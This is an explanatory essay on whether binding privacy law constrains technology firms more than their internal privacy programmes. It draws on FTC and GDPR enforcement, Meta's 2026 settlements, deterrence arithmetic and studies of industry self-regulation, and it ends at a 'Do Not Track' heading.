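# Whether laws with penalties constrain technology firms better than their own safety programmes: the evidence from privacy

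## What is being compared?

Privacy law governs how organisations collect, use and share information about people. Technology companies also regulate themselves by employing privacy staff, writing rules for their engineers, reviewing products before launch and commissioning audits. People have long argued over whether the law changes companies' conduct more than these efforts do, and the rise of artificial intelligence has revived the argument. Privacy offers good evidence because its regulators have a long record of orders and penalties against large technology firms.

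Binding law here means a rule in a statute or order, a regulator that can investigate, and a penalty for a breach. It usually also includes conduct terms, the parts of an order or settlement that set out what a company must do or stop doing, rather than what it must pay. An internal programme is the staff, rules, reviews and audits by which a company polices its own conduct. However large, sincere or expensive the programme is, the company can rewrite it, cut its funding or close it at any time, and nobody outside can stop that. A law or programme constrains a company only if it makes the company do something it would otherwise not have done, which usually means giving up some money or speed.

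### From voluntary rules to binding ones

Most arrangements in practice fall between these two extremes. An industry code is a form of self-regulation, meaning rules that a company or an industry sets and enforces for itself without being required to by law. Typically a trade association drafts the code, and its harshest penalty is to expel a member.

The law can also apply to a company's voluntary promises. In the United States, a company that publishes a promise and breaks it may have deceived its customers, and deception is illegal even if no law required the promise. The Privacy Shield, a scheme that companies joined voluntarily so that they could legally move personal data from the European Union to the US, relied on this rule. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica let its membership lapse but continued to claim that it belonged. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair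 and deceptive business practices, including those involving privacy, found that claim deceptive. However, a company can limit its exposure to this kind of enforcement by promising less.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, provides for voluntary codes supervised by regulators. An association may draft a code, but a regulator must approve it. A monitoring body accredited by the regulator can suspend or expel members, and must tell the regulator when it does. Companies can also earn a data protection seal, valid for at most three years. Joining a code or seeking a seal is optional, and a seal does not reduce a company's legal responsibility, but the regulator must take codes and seals into account when it sets a fine.

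A consent order is a binding order that a company accepts to settle a case, usually without admitting the allegations. It applies only to that company. The company's lawyers negotiate the wording, but once the order is final, the company cannot change the terms by itself.

Some laws, such as the GDPR, require companies to have an internal programme. Companies the GDPR covers must keep records of what they do with personal data, with some exceptions for small ones. They must assess in advance any use likely to put people at high risk, and consult the regulator if they cannot reduce that risk. Many must also appoint a data protection officer who reports to top management, but management may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss the officer for doing it. Regulators can fine a company that neglects these duties even if nobody was harmed.

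Here the law works through the company's internal programme, so the two cannot be neatly compared as alternatives. We can still ask whether a programme does more when someone outside the company can punish it for failing. Most of the useful evidence bears on that question.

### How the FTC punishes

The US has no comprehensive federal privacy law. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026, leaving states to continue setting their own rules* (Quinlan, 2026) describes repeated failed bills and little hope for the current one, the SECURE Data Act. States have filled part of the gap. *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026) reports a technology trade association's count of 23 states with comprehensive laws, some not yet in force. The main federal tool is still the general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in the FTC Act, which predates the internet.

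In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) calls a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choice. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits elsewhere. When the agency has reason to believe that a company has acted deceptively or unfairly, it can issue a complaint. The company may contest the complaint before an administrative judge or sign a consent agreement. If it settles or loses, the usual result is an order about its future conduct. The company owes a civil penalty, which is money paid to the state without a criminal conviction, only if it later breaks that order, and a federal court must set the amount.

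So a first violation often costs a company nothing in penalties. Joe Simons, then the FTC's chairman, told reporters that "if you're not under order, we can't get civil penalties" (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Leverages Its Limited Clout in Facebook Settlement*). This is slightly overstated, and the Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority Under the Federal Trade Commission Act* (2022) sets out the exceptions. Congress has attached penalties to some specific laws, such as the one on children's online privacy. The FTC can also seek them from a company that knowingly breaks one of its formal trade rules, or that knows the agency has already ruled the same practice unlawful in a contested case against someone else. For years the agency also used its power to seek injunctions as a way to get money from first-time violators, until the Supreme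 Court ended this practice in 2021.

For its report *Internet Privacy* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 101 internet privacy actions that the FTC had filed over ten years. Nearly all ended in settlements that required the company to act. Most carried no civil penalty, because the FTC had no authority to impose one for those violations. Most of the industry representatives GAO interviewed liked this case-by-case approach and thought fixed rules could hinder innovation. Consumer advocates and most of the former commissioners interviewed wanted the FTC to write and enforce rules. Some interviewees also wanted penalties for first violations.

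### Cambridge Analytica and the Facebook penalty

The affair behind most of the evidence on Facebook (now Meta) began with a personality survey. Aleksandr Kogan, an app developer, had an app registered on an old version of Facebook's developer interface. According to the FTC, that version let apps collect data from users and their Facebook friends. Facebook introduced a version without this feature in 2014 but gave existing apps extra time to switch, which made Kogan's app attractive to Cambridge Analytica, a company that profiled voters. People received a small fee for answering the survey. The FTC's summary of its complaints says that almost half at first refused to share their profile data, and that the app then told users it would not collect their names or other identifying details. It did collect the ID numbers that led to their profiles. The FTC (2019) complaint alleged that the app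 collected data from 250,000 to 270,000 users and 50 to 65 million of their friends; Facebook had disclosed in April 2018 that the affair might involve up to 87 million people. The FTC alleged that Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and its chief executive, Alexander Nix, turned the data into personality scores and matched these with US voter records. Kogan and Nix settled. Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, never answered the complaint, and in December 2019 the FTC's commissioners found that it had deceived consumers.

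Facebook's own case was separate and followed the American sequence, in which an order comes first and a penalty later. In 2012 the company accepted a consent order that barred it from misrepresenting how far users could control their data and required it to run a reasonable privacy programme. In July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had broken this order. The company also accepted a new 20-year order, in force since 2020, with much stricter rules for its conduct. Under the new order, an independent assessor, an outside firm that the regulator approves and the company pays, tests the privacy programme. Named officers must also provide regular certifications, which are signed statements that the company complies.

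The Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty* (2019), which put the settlement before a court, explains that the FTC started from about 900 million views of Facebook pages with allegedly deceptive statements on them. It counted each view as one violation, and the $5 billion settlement came to about $5.56 a view. The parties negotiated that sum, and the legal maximum can have had little to do with it. The maximum is now $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, and 900 million violations at that rate would come to almost $48 trillion.

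One allegation in the case, unrelated to the 2012 order, was that Facebook took phone numbers people had supplied for account security and used them for advertising. If this had been the FTC's first case against Facebook, that practice alone would probably have led to an order but no civil penalty. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the court did not have to decide whether they were true before approving the settlement.

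### How the GDPR differs

Under the GDPR, a European regulator can fine a company for a first infringement. The maximum fine is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for failures in the required internal programme, and €20 million or 4% for breaches of the basic principles, of people's rights or of a regulator's order. The European Commission's *What if my company/organisation fails to comply with the data protection rules?* also lists warnings, reprimands and temporary or permanent bans on using the data. Individuals can complain to the regulator, go to court themselves and claim compensation.

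This is a good deal stricter than the American system for a first offender, but it can be more lenient for a repeat offender. Facebook's 2018 revenue was $55.8 billion, so a single fine at the 4% ceiling would have been about $2.2 billion, less than half of what the company paid the FTC.

The European system has also been slow to handle complaints that cross borders. The regulator in the country of the company's main European base normally leads, and the other regulators can object to its draft decision. Procedures also differ from country to country. Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*, a law firm's briefing, connects these criticisms with a new EU regulation that sets deadlines for cross-border cases, but only for those that begin after 2 April 2027. The GDPR may also change. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported in October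 2026 that national governments had agreed their position on amendments, which they must still negotiate with the other EU institutions.

### What to measure, and against what

Studies of privacy rules use "effect" to mean very different things, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same. The easiest to count are inputs, such as budgets, headcount, completed reviews and updated policies. A company can produce plenty of these and still treat data much as it did before. Scholars use the term "symbolic compliance" for policies, positions and paperwork that look like obedience to a law but change little in practice.

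A company's actual data practices, meaning what it collects, how long it keeps the data and who else gets it, are a more direct measure of constraint. Outsiders can observe some of this, such as by counting the tracking tools on a website, but they can see little of what happens on a company's own servers. The Facebook case shows how much practice can differ from paperwork. The 2012 order required a privacy programme, but the FTC alleged that Facebook, while under that order, let some developers keep receiving friends' data until June 2018, four years after the company announced that this would stop.

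Privacy law ultimately exists to prevent harm to people, which is the hardest thing to measure. Someone whose data leaks may suffer fraud years later and never learn where the thief got the details. Most of the people in Kogan's data had never used his app. Regulators also find harm hard to measure, which may be one reason the FTC based its Facebook calculation on page views. The GDPR requires a regulator setting a fine to consider the damage people suffered, the character of the infringement and the company's safeguards separately, and evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

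Even with the right outcome measure, it is hard to choose a fair comparison. An ideal experiment would assign binding orders to technology firms at random and then track their conduct. In practice, regulators impose orders on companies they already suspect. If those companies later commit more violations than their rivals, the order may have failed, or the companies may have been worse from the start. They are also watched more closely. Facebook's current order requires it to report any incident in which the data of 500 or more users has been compromised, within 30 days of discovery. A rival with no order might have the same incident and never tell the FTC, so an order can raise the number of known failures even while conduct is improving.

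It is also hard to find an internal programme at a large technology firm that developed without the influence of any law. Some exist because an order requires them. Others may owe something to the bills that keep coming before Congress, or to the GDPR's rule that regulators count good safeguards in a company's favour when setting a fine. Part of what these programmes achieve should therefore be credited to deterrence, the prevention of violations by the prospect of being caught and punished. The law can also get credit it does not deserve, since a company may do something to keep its customers and then report it as compliance.

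Much of the evidence is also confidential. FTC investigations are generally non-public. Under the GDPR, data protection officers have a duty of secrecy about their work. Facebook's quarterly privacy reports go to its chief executive and the independent assessor, and to the FTC on request. Failures are more likely to become public than successes, because the press reports complaints but rarely hears about products that an internal reviewer stopped. This probably makes internal programmes look worse than they are, though nobody knows by how much.

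Researchers use second-best comparisons, such as the same company before and after an order, or companies that a new law affects heavily against others that it barely affects. Even these comparisons can fail when several pressures coincide. Facebook disclosed the scale of the Cambridge Analytica affair in April 2018, the GDPR began to apply in May, and, by the FTC's account, the last of the developers in question lost access to friends' data in June. The company was under pressure from the public scandal, the new European law and the old American order in those weeks, and the dates alone cannot show which of them led it to act.

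## When does breaking the law pay?

Most thinking about penalties starts from *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), by the economist Gary Becker. Becker treated offenders as people who weigh the expected gain from an offence against the chance and size of a punishment. This describes a large company better than it describes someone who acts on impulse, as in a bar fight, because a company employs lawyers and finance staff to make this kind of calculation.

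### The deterrence condition

Suppose that a forbidden practice would bring a company G in extra profit, compared with complying. The chance that a regulator or court punishes it is p, and the penalty is F, which here includes any profit the company has to hand back. On average, then, breaking the law costs pF. Becker's basic model has no delay in it, but real cases take years, and the company can use the money in the meantime. If the penalty comes t years later and the company discounts future costs at a rate of r a year, the expected penalty is worth pF/(1 + r)^t today. A company that cares only about expected profit complies when

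G < pF / (1 + r)^t

or, put as a minimum for the penalty, when F is greater than G(1 + r)^t / p.

If a firm gains $1 billion from an illegal practice and has a 10% chance of being punished eight years later, the penalty must be at least about $18.5 billion to offset the gain. This assumes a discount rate of 8%, at which $1 billion grows to about $1.85 billion over eight years, and dividing that by 0.1 gives the minimum penalty. If punishment came at once, $10 billion would be enough. Halving the delay to four years lowers the minimum only to about $13.6 billion, whereas doubling the chance of punishment instead lowers it to about $9.3 billion.

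Becker instead concluded from the same trade-off that a state could save money by catching few offenders and fining them heavily, because catching offenders is expensive and collecting fines is cheap. This approach is limited with companies, because no company can pay more than it has and courts rarely impose penalties near the legal maximum. Before the 2026 trial discussed below, Meta warned in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that legal experts thought this unlikely or impossible. The F that matters to a company's planners is the amount they expect to pay.

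### Scam advertising at Meta

Outsiders seldom see a company's own estimate of that sum. In November 2025, however, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz published *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*, based on internal documents. In one, from late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In another, it estimated that the more obviously suspicious scam advertisements brought in about $7 billion a year.

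Meta expected regulatory fines of up to $1 billion, according to the documents. Staff concluded that the $3.5 billion Meta earned every six months from the scam advertisements carrying the most legal risk was almost certainly more than the likely cost of a settlement. Horwitz also reported that Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher prices to those it suspected with less certainty. In early 2025 the team that vetted advertisers could not take measures costing more than 0.15% of total revenue.

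Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He called the 10% estimate rough and said it included many legitimate advertisements, but did not supply a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also disputed one document's account that leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to. Meta said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

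These figures fit the deterrence condition well. The $1 billion appears to be F, before any allowance for delay or the chance of escaping punishment. If at least half of the $3.5 billion was profit that stricter vetting would have removed, a $1 billion fine would have been less than six months' gain, even if it were certain and immediate.

But the comparison is an imperfect test. It uses revenue rather than profit, and Meta may have earned much of that revenue lawfully, since the advertisers committed the fraud and American law broadly protects platforms from liability for what others post. The documents also contained plans to reduce the share of revenue from such advertisements over the following years, which a company guided only by expected fines would have had little reason to make. The comparison shows that Meta staff weighed penalties against revenue, but not how often this determined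 what the company did.

### What deters companies in practice

Research on other kinds of corporate offending gives the simple model only partial support. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2016) pooled the results of earlier studies of corporate crime. It covered new laws, punishments, regulators' ordinary work, such as inspections, and combinations of these, and treated offending by companies and by individuals separately. Punishment alone had no consistent deterrent effect, and single measures in general had small or uncertain effects. Regular inspections with some education or cooperation looked more promising, and combinations of measures had the clearest effect.

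The underlying studies varied in quality, and few were true experiments. They also dealt mainly with matters such as pollution and workplace safety, where an inspector can visit a site and take a sample, which isn't possible with a recommendation system. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that a big enough fine will make firms comply by itself.

Newer work helps explain why combinations do better. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studied the American workplace safety agency, which issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a set amount. The paper compared cases just above and just below that amount, which were otherwise much alike. After a press release, other workplaces nearby improved their compliance by as much as the agency could have achieved with about 210 inspections. The fines hardly differed between the two groups, so the publicity must have caused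 most of the improvement.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, examined air pollution rules under which repeat offenders face closer supervision and higher fines. In their model of how plants decide to invest, abolishing this escalation while keeping total fines constant would raise the damage from pollution by 164%. This result comes from a simulation fitted to data on real plants, but it gives some support to the American practice of treating a first privacy violation leniently. That approach depends on someone watching for a second violation and on a much harsher response to it.

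### The 2026 settlement between Meta and the states

The largest recent test of penalties on a platform is a case about teenagers that a group of states brought against Meta in federal court in October 2023. The states alleged that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by young people, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 in breach of federal privacy law. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later in a settlement. Meta denied the allegations and admitted nothing, and no jury ruled on them.

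Reports of the total in Meta's agreement ranged from $16.7 billion to $18 billion, and Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) gave both figures. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), which goes through the agreement line by line, shows that the figures differ mostly because they include different things.

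| Reported maximum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $16.7 billion | Ten instalments: $11.7 billion guaranteed and $5.0 billion conditional |
| $17.1 billion | The instalments plus $459 million for older claims about Facebook data that reached third parties |
| $17.2 billion | All of the above plus $75 million for the states' costs |
| About $18 billion | All of the above plus a separate deal with Texas |

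The Texas deal was worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Excluding Texas, the guaranteed minimum is about $12.2 billion. Meta had to pay the first instalment and the two smaller sums by 26 September 2026, and the remaining instalments are due each January from 2027.

The number of states varies for similar reasons. Twenty-nine states brought the 2023 federal suit, and four of them were the plaintiffs at the trial. The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives the total as 51 attorneys general. Meta counts 52 because it includes Texas, which has a separate deal. Florida and New Mexico are the only states with neither deal.

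The $459 million is the part closest to ordinary privacy law, and it shows how delay works in the formula. California filed its complaint in December 2025, more than seven years after the Cambridge Analytica affair became public, and the payment was due in September 2026. A company discounting at 8% a year would have valued that payment at about $240 million in 2018.

Most of the conduct terms deal with time and attention. Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and a default block from midnight to 6am. Only a parent can loosen either. Messaging and videos of 22 minutes or longer do not count towards the two hours, so Meta has some reason to steer teenagers towards long videos. Notifications stop from 10pm to 7am and, with some exceptions, during school hours. Meta must hide the number of likes by default, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery,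 and offer a non-personalised feed. It must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content in English or Spanish within six hours.

Meta must also have a system for checking ages within a year, and the system must meet set error rates. If Meta buys a commercial method, for example, the method may mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults. Meta must also find and remove users under 13, and must not make misleading statements about its safety features. The time limits last for five years and most other terms for ten.

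An independent auditor, whom Meta pays and the states help to choose, gets access to staff, systems and raw data. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness but need not follow the auditor's other recommendations. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, who worried that the states would have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. The auditor must publish a summary of each report, but parents and researchers may never see the data behind it.

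Meta owes the conditional $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent limits on teenagers' time and comparable payment terms apply to the richest of them. Meta's own limits would then also tighten, to one hour on each app and a block from 10pm to 7am. The arrangement gives the states a financial reason to pursue the other companies. It also protects Meta from paying the extra money before its competitors face equivalent limits. On the day of the settlement, Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules.

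### New Mexico's judgment

New Mexico sued Meta alone, and in March 2026 a jury found that the company had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who used Meta's platforms because the company had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The civil penalty was $375 million, at the maximum of $5,000 per violation.

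A second phase, without a jury, dealt with public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health or safety of the community. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly for mental health treatment. The state had wanted the fund to cover 15 years, but Biedscheid allowed five and reduced the sum further because other platforms shared the blame.

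The jury based its amount on the number of teenagers misled, and the judge based the other on the cost of repairing the damage. Neither amount depended on what Meta had gained. Both methods are sensible, but either can produce a payment well below the profit from the conduct. Such a payment is too small to deter the conduct, however large it looks.

The judgment also orders changes for five years. Meta must limit teenagers to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. The multistate settlement has a lower limit of two hours a day, but parents in New Mexico cannot lift theirs. Meta may not recommend teenagers' accounts to adult strangers and must stop those adults from messaging them. It must also prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with teenagers. Gioino (2026) reported in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections New Mexico already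 won at trial* that Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, regretted that the multistate settlement lacked a direct chatbot ban and had weaker safeguards on private messages.

Many of the terms were Meta's own proposals. Biedscheid wrote that the company had made "significant improvements" to its protections for adolescents during the case. Those improvements could have resulted from the lawsuit, from work already under way, or from the other cases and bad publicity of those years. The judgment's effect is clearer. Before August 2026, Meta could have dropped the minimum protections at any time, but now it cannot weaken them until the five years are up unless the state agrees in writing or the court allows it.

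Biedscheid refused the state's most ambitious requests. The proposed outside monitor had no clear standards to apply, and the demands for new algorithms were too vague. Limits on autoplay and endless scrolling might have breached constitutional protection for speech, or the federal law that shields platforms from liability for other people's posts. They would also have burdened Meta alone and might have sent teenagers to its competitors. Biedscheid thought such limits should come from a legislature and apply to the whole industry.

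Before this phase began, Meta threatened to leave New Mexico. In a statement quoted in *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico* (Gioino, 2026), the company called the state's demands technically impractical and said that, without a workable solution, it might "have no choice but to remove access" for everyone in the state. It conceded that withdrawing was not in its interests. Torrez called the threat a publicity stunt and said Meta had redesigned its products before to keep access to markets.

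Meta's threat to leave New Mexico made some sense. The state has about 0.6% of the American population, and a company can leave if complying with a state's terms on its future conduct would cost more than it earns there. A small state therefore has less power over conduct than its penalties suggest. Leaving would not have cancelled the $375 million penalty, which covered past violations, and the threat would work less well against 47 states at once. The judge rejected several of the demands Meta had objected to, but gave legal and practical reasons and did not rely on the threat.

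### Penalties beside revenue

People usually judge whether a penalty is large by comparing it with the company's revenue. The table uses revenue from the year before each penalty or settlement and converts European fines at the exchange rates of the time.

| Payment | Amount | Annual revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, FTC, 2019 | $5 billion | $55.8 billion | 9% |
| Meta, GDPR fine, 2023 | €1.2 billion (about $1.3 billion) | $116.6 billion | 1.1% |
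| Meta, Texas settlement, 2024 | $1.4 billion over five years | $134.9 billion | 1% |
| TikTok, GDPR fine, 2025 | €530 million (about $600 million) | about $155 billion (ByteDance, its parent) | 0.4% |
| Google, Texas settlement, 2025 | $1.375 billion | $350 billion (Alphabet, its parent) | 0.4% |
| Meta, New Mexico judgment, 2026 | $942 million | $201 billion | 0.5% |
| Meta, multistate settlement, 2026 | $12.2 to $17.2 billion over ten years | $201 billion | 6% to 9% |

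Both European fines came from the Irish regulator and concerned transfers of personal data, to the United States in Meta's case and to China in TikTok's. Both fines are far below the 4% ceiling, and both companies challenged them in court, which postpones payment. Meta's 2024 Texas case was about facial recognition in Facebook's photo tagging, as Calma reported for The Verge. Google's Texas case covered location tracking, private browsing and biometric data. ByteDance does not publish full accounts, so its revenue figure is a press estimate.

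Hong (2026), in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement*, calculated that the multistate settlement was more than 12 times the next largest privacy settlement by a big technology company in four years. But it costs Meta less than the total suggests, because the payments are spread out. One guaranteed instalment is about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Discounted at the 8% rate used earlier, the guaranteed payments were worth about $9.4 billion when the first fell due. Meta expected to record a charge of about $10 billion. The cost after tax may be lower still, because the states agreed to classify at least half of the money as restitution and repair, which American companies can generally deduct. At the federal rate of 21%, that would save Meta roughly a tenth of what it pays.

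Comparing a penalty with the company's revenue is common, but it is also the wrong way to judge deterrence, because revenue shows only how easily the company can pay. A penalty of 0.5% of revenue is ample if the violation earned 0.05%, and a penalty of 9% is too small if the company's whole business grew out of the violation. The formula requires an estimate of the gain, which regulators almost never publish.

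*Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in annual ad revenue from U.S. youth* (Raffoul et al., 2023) provides a rough starting point for teenage users. It estimated, from a simulation using survey and market data, that Instagram earned about $4.8 billion from American users under 18 in 2022. Only part of that could be the gain from unlawful conduct, since teenagers would use Instagram even without deception or compulsive design. If a fifth of it depended on the disputed practices, which is purely an assumption, the gain would have been nearly $1 billion a year, before costs.

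If a planner at Meta in 2016 had foreseen a one-in-ten chance of paying the guaranteed part of this settlement ten years later, the expected payment, discounted at 8% a year, would have been about $435 million. Avoiding the practices would have made sense only if they were going to earn less than that in total. At even odds, the threshold would have been about $2.2 billion. On these numbers, a company considering only this payment would have gone ahead.

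### Are fines just a cost of doing business?

Many critics of the settlement reached that conclusion without doing the arithmetic. The child advocacy group Fairplay told Gioino that the payments were too small to change how Meta pursues young users. Julie Scelfo, who founded Mothers Against Media Addiction, pointed out that the total was about 1% of the company's market value. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) was less concerned with the amount than with the data practices behind the harm, which it thought the settlement had not addressed. Facebook's history partly supports the critics. The company paid $5 billion in 2019, and its annual revenue in 2025 was more than three and a half times its 2018 revenue.

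James Steyer of Common Sense Media, another child advocacy group, drew the opposite lesson. He argued that Meta settled because damaging evidence was coming out at the trial and new legislation was pending in California, and that the prospect of "paying real money works". Meta did accept limits in August 2026 that it had not adopted in the years before. But money was only one of the three pressures in Steyer's account.

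The fine is only part of what a company loses when it breaks the law. People most often mention the loss of reputation, and its size depends heavily on who the victims are. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied companies that American regulators had punished for misleading investors. Lost reputation cost those companies more than 7.5 times as much as all the legal penalties combined. But in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies lost only about as much market value as the legal penalties would explain. Investors who have been cheated can demand better terms next time, while people who live downstream of a factory usually have no dealings with it.

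Privacy victims seem closer to the second group. Facebook's paying customers are advertisers, and the misuse of users' data did not hurt them. Users can leave, but having friends on the site discourages it. Damage to reputation is therefore unlikely to multiply a privacy fine sevenfold.

A company can pay a fine and carry on. Conduct terms can order it to stop, which removes the future gain, and can give an auditor access to raw data, which raises the chance that somebody notices a relapse. Their effect depends on what they leave out. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement does not deal with endless scrolling. Terms can also end early. PPC Land noted that in August 2026 the Justice Department moved to cancel a 2019 children's privacy order against TikTok after the company paid $400 million.

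The multistate settlement does not release Meta from claims by individuals or school districts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury had already found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million. That sum is trivial for either company, but many similar claims are pending, and James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, expected them to continue despite the settlement. The settlement does give Meta some protection, because it admits no liability and other plaintiffs generally cannot use it as evidence. For a company's planners, F is the total of all these payments, so it is larger than any one regulator's fine and much harder to predict.

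### Deterring lawful conduct

If the expected penalty is too low, the obvious remedy is a much higher one. The difficulty is that courts and regulators make mistakes, and the law is often unclear. Suppose that a company which obeys the law still has a chance q of punishment. Obeying then reduces its risk only from p to q, and the condition becomes

G < (p − q)F / (1 + r)^t

With a 2% chance of mistaken punishment, the penalty in the earlier example has to rise from $18.5 billion to about $23.1 billion. A law-abiding company then faces an expected cost of $250 million in today's money, so it will drop any lawful product that would earn less than that. Better investigation avoids this problem because it can raise the chance of punishing the guilty (p) and lower the chance of punishing the innocent (q).

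In Becker's analysis, the ideal fine reflects the harm done. An offender whose gain exceeds that harm would break the law and pay the fine, and Becker accepted this. His approach makes sense for some breaches of technical rules, but it is harder to accept for the exploitation of children. It also requires an estimate of harm that privacy regulators rarely have.

The Meta settlement already places some burdens on lawful users. To find the teenagers, Meta has to assess everyone's age, and it must treat a new user as a teenager if it has not assessed their age within 14 days, even if the user claims to be an adult. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Gioino that this carried significant risks to privacy and free expression. It is odd for a privacy penalty to lead a company to collect more personal data, although the agreement limits how long Meta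 may keep data it gathers only for age checks.

Withdrawal from New Mexico would have been more drastic. According to figures from the trial, Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024, and just over a million adult users. The adults would have lost a service they were allowed to use.

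## What have companies' own privacy programmes achieved?

Penalties can be too low to deter, or so high that they drive out lawful services. Supporters of self-regulation think companies can avoid both problems by policing themselves. The engineers who build a product know what data it collects, while a regulator has to ask. A company can change its rules in weeks, far faster than Congress can pass a law. When Apple or Google changes its app store rules, the new rules can reach developers in almost every country at once, which no national regulator can achieve.

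Companies may also profit from being trusted with personal data, but only if customers can tell which companies protect it. In a laboratory experiment for *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, Tsai, Egelman, Cranor and Acquisti (2011) had people buy real goods with their own payment cards and keep whatever money they saved. When search results showed a simple privacy rating beside each shop, buyers paid about 60 cents more on a $15 purchase to buy from a more private one. Without the ratings, they mostly looked for the lowest price.

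### Privacy seals

Privacy seals were an early attempt to show customers which websites protected their privacy. From the late 1990s, organisations such as TRUSTe and BBBOnline let websites display a seal if they met certain standards. For *Privacy Online* (2000), the FTC surveyed commercial websites and found a seal on about 8% of a random sample and 45% of the most popular sites. Only 20% of the random sample at least partly followed all four practices the agency considered basic: notice, choice, access and security. The FTC asked Congress for a law but dropped the request the next year under a new chairman.

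In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman tested whether certified sites were more trustworthy than a large sample of other sites visited by customers of an American internet provider. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that downloaded each site's programs and gave the site a fresh email address to see whether spam followed. By this measure, 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

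Edelman's explanation was adverse selection. A dubious shop gains much more from a badge than an honest, well-known one does, so a badge that is easy to get attracts dubious applicants. TRUSTe also earned its fees from the sites it certified. Sites with the BBBOnline seal, which was harder to get, were slightly more trustworthy than average. SiteAdvisor's tests covered spam and unwanted software better than the sale of personal data. Nearly 95% of TRUSTe's sites passed them, but a customer who took TRUSTe's seal as a sign of safety would have done slightly worse than one who ignored it.

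In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had told the public it rechecked every certified site each year, but had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and accepted a consent order.

### Opting out of targeted advertising

Online advertisers created their first code in 2000, while the FTC was pressing for legislation. The Network Advertising Initiative, a trade group, offered a web page where people could opt out of advertising based on their browsing. In a critical history for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, Pam Dixon (2007) found that the group had shrunk to two members within a few years, once the threat of a law had faded. It grew again when regulators' interest returned. A larger body, the Digital Advertising Alliance, later introduced a small blue icon that advertisers were supposed to put on targeted advertisements.

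In *Tracking the Trackers* (2011), Jonathan Mayer, then a graduate student at Stanford, used the opt-outs of 64 of the initiative's members and checked which cookies, the small files that identify a browser, remained. About half of the companies left their tracking cookies in place. Most of them were still complying with the code, which required them to stop showing targeted advertisements but let them keep collecting data. At least eight had promised in their own policies to stop tracking but left the cookies in place anyway.

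In *AdChoices?* (2011), Komanduri, Shay, Norcie and colleagues checked the privacy policies and opt-out tools of the alliance's members, and the advertisements on 100 popular websites. Most members met some of the requirements, but many advertisements lacked the required icon two years after the alliance had published its rules. The alliance's enforcement programme has published more than 100 cases and can refer uncooperative companies to the FTC. Companies usually fix the problem when the programme contacts them.

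Few people used the opt-out. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found that only 0.23% of American advertisements on one large exchange went to people who had opted out, and that those advertisements earned about 52% less than comparable ones. Multiplying the two figures suggests that the scheme cost sellers of advertising space about 0.1% of their revenue, so it barely constrained the industry even where members followed it perfectly.

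### Do Not Track

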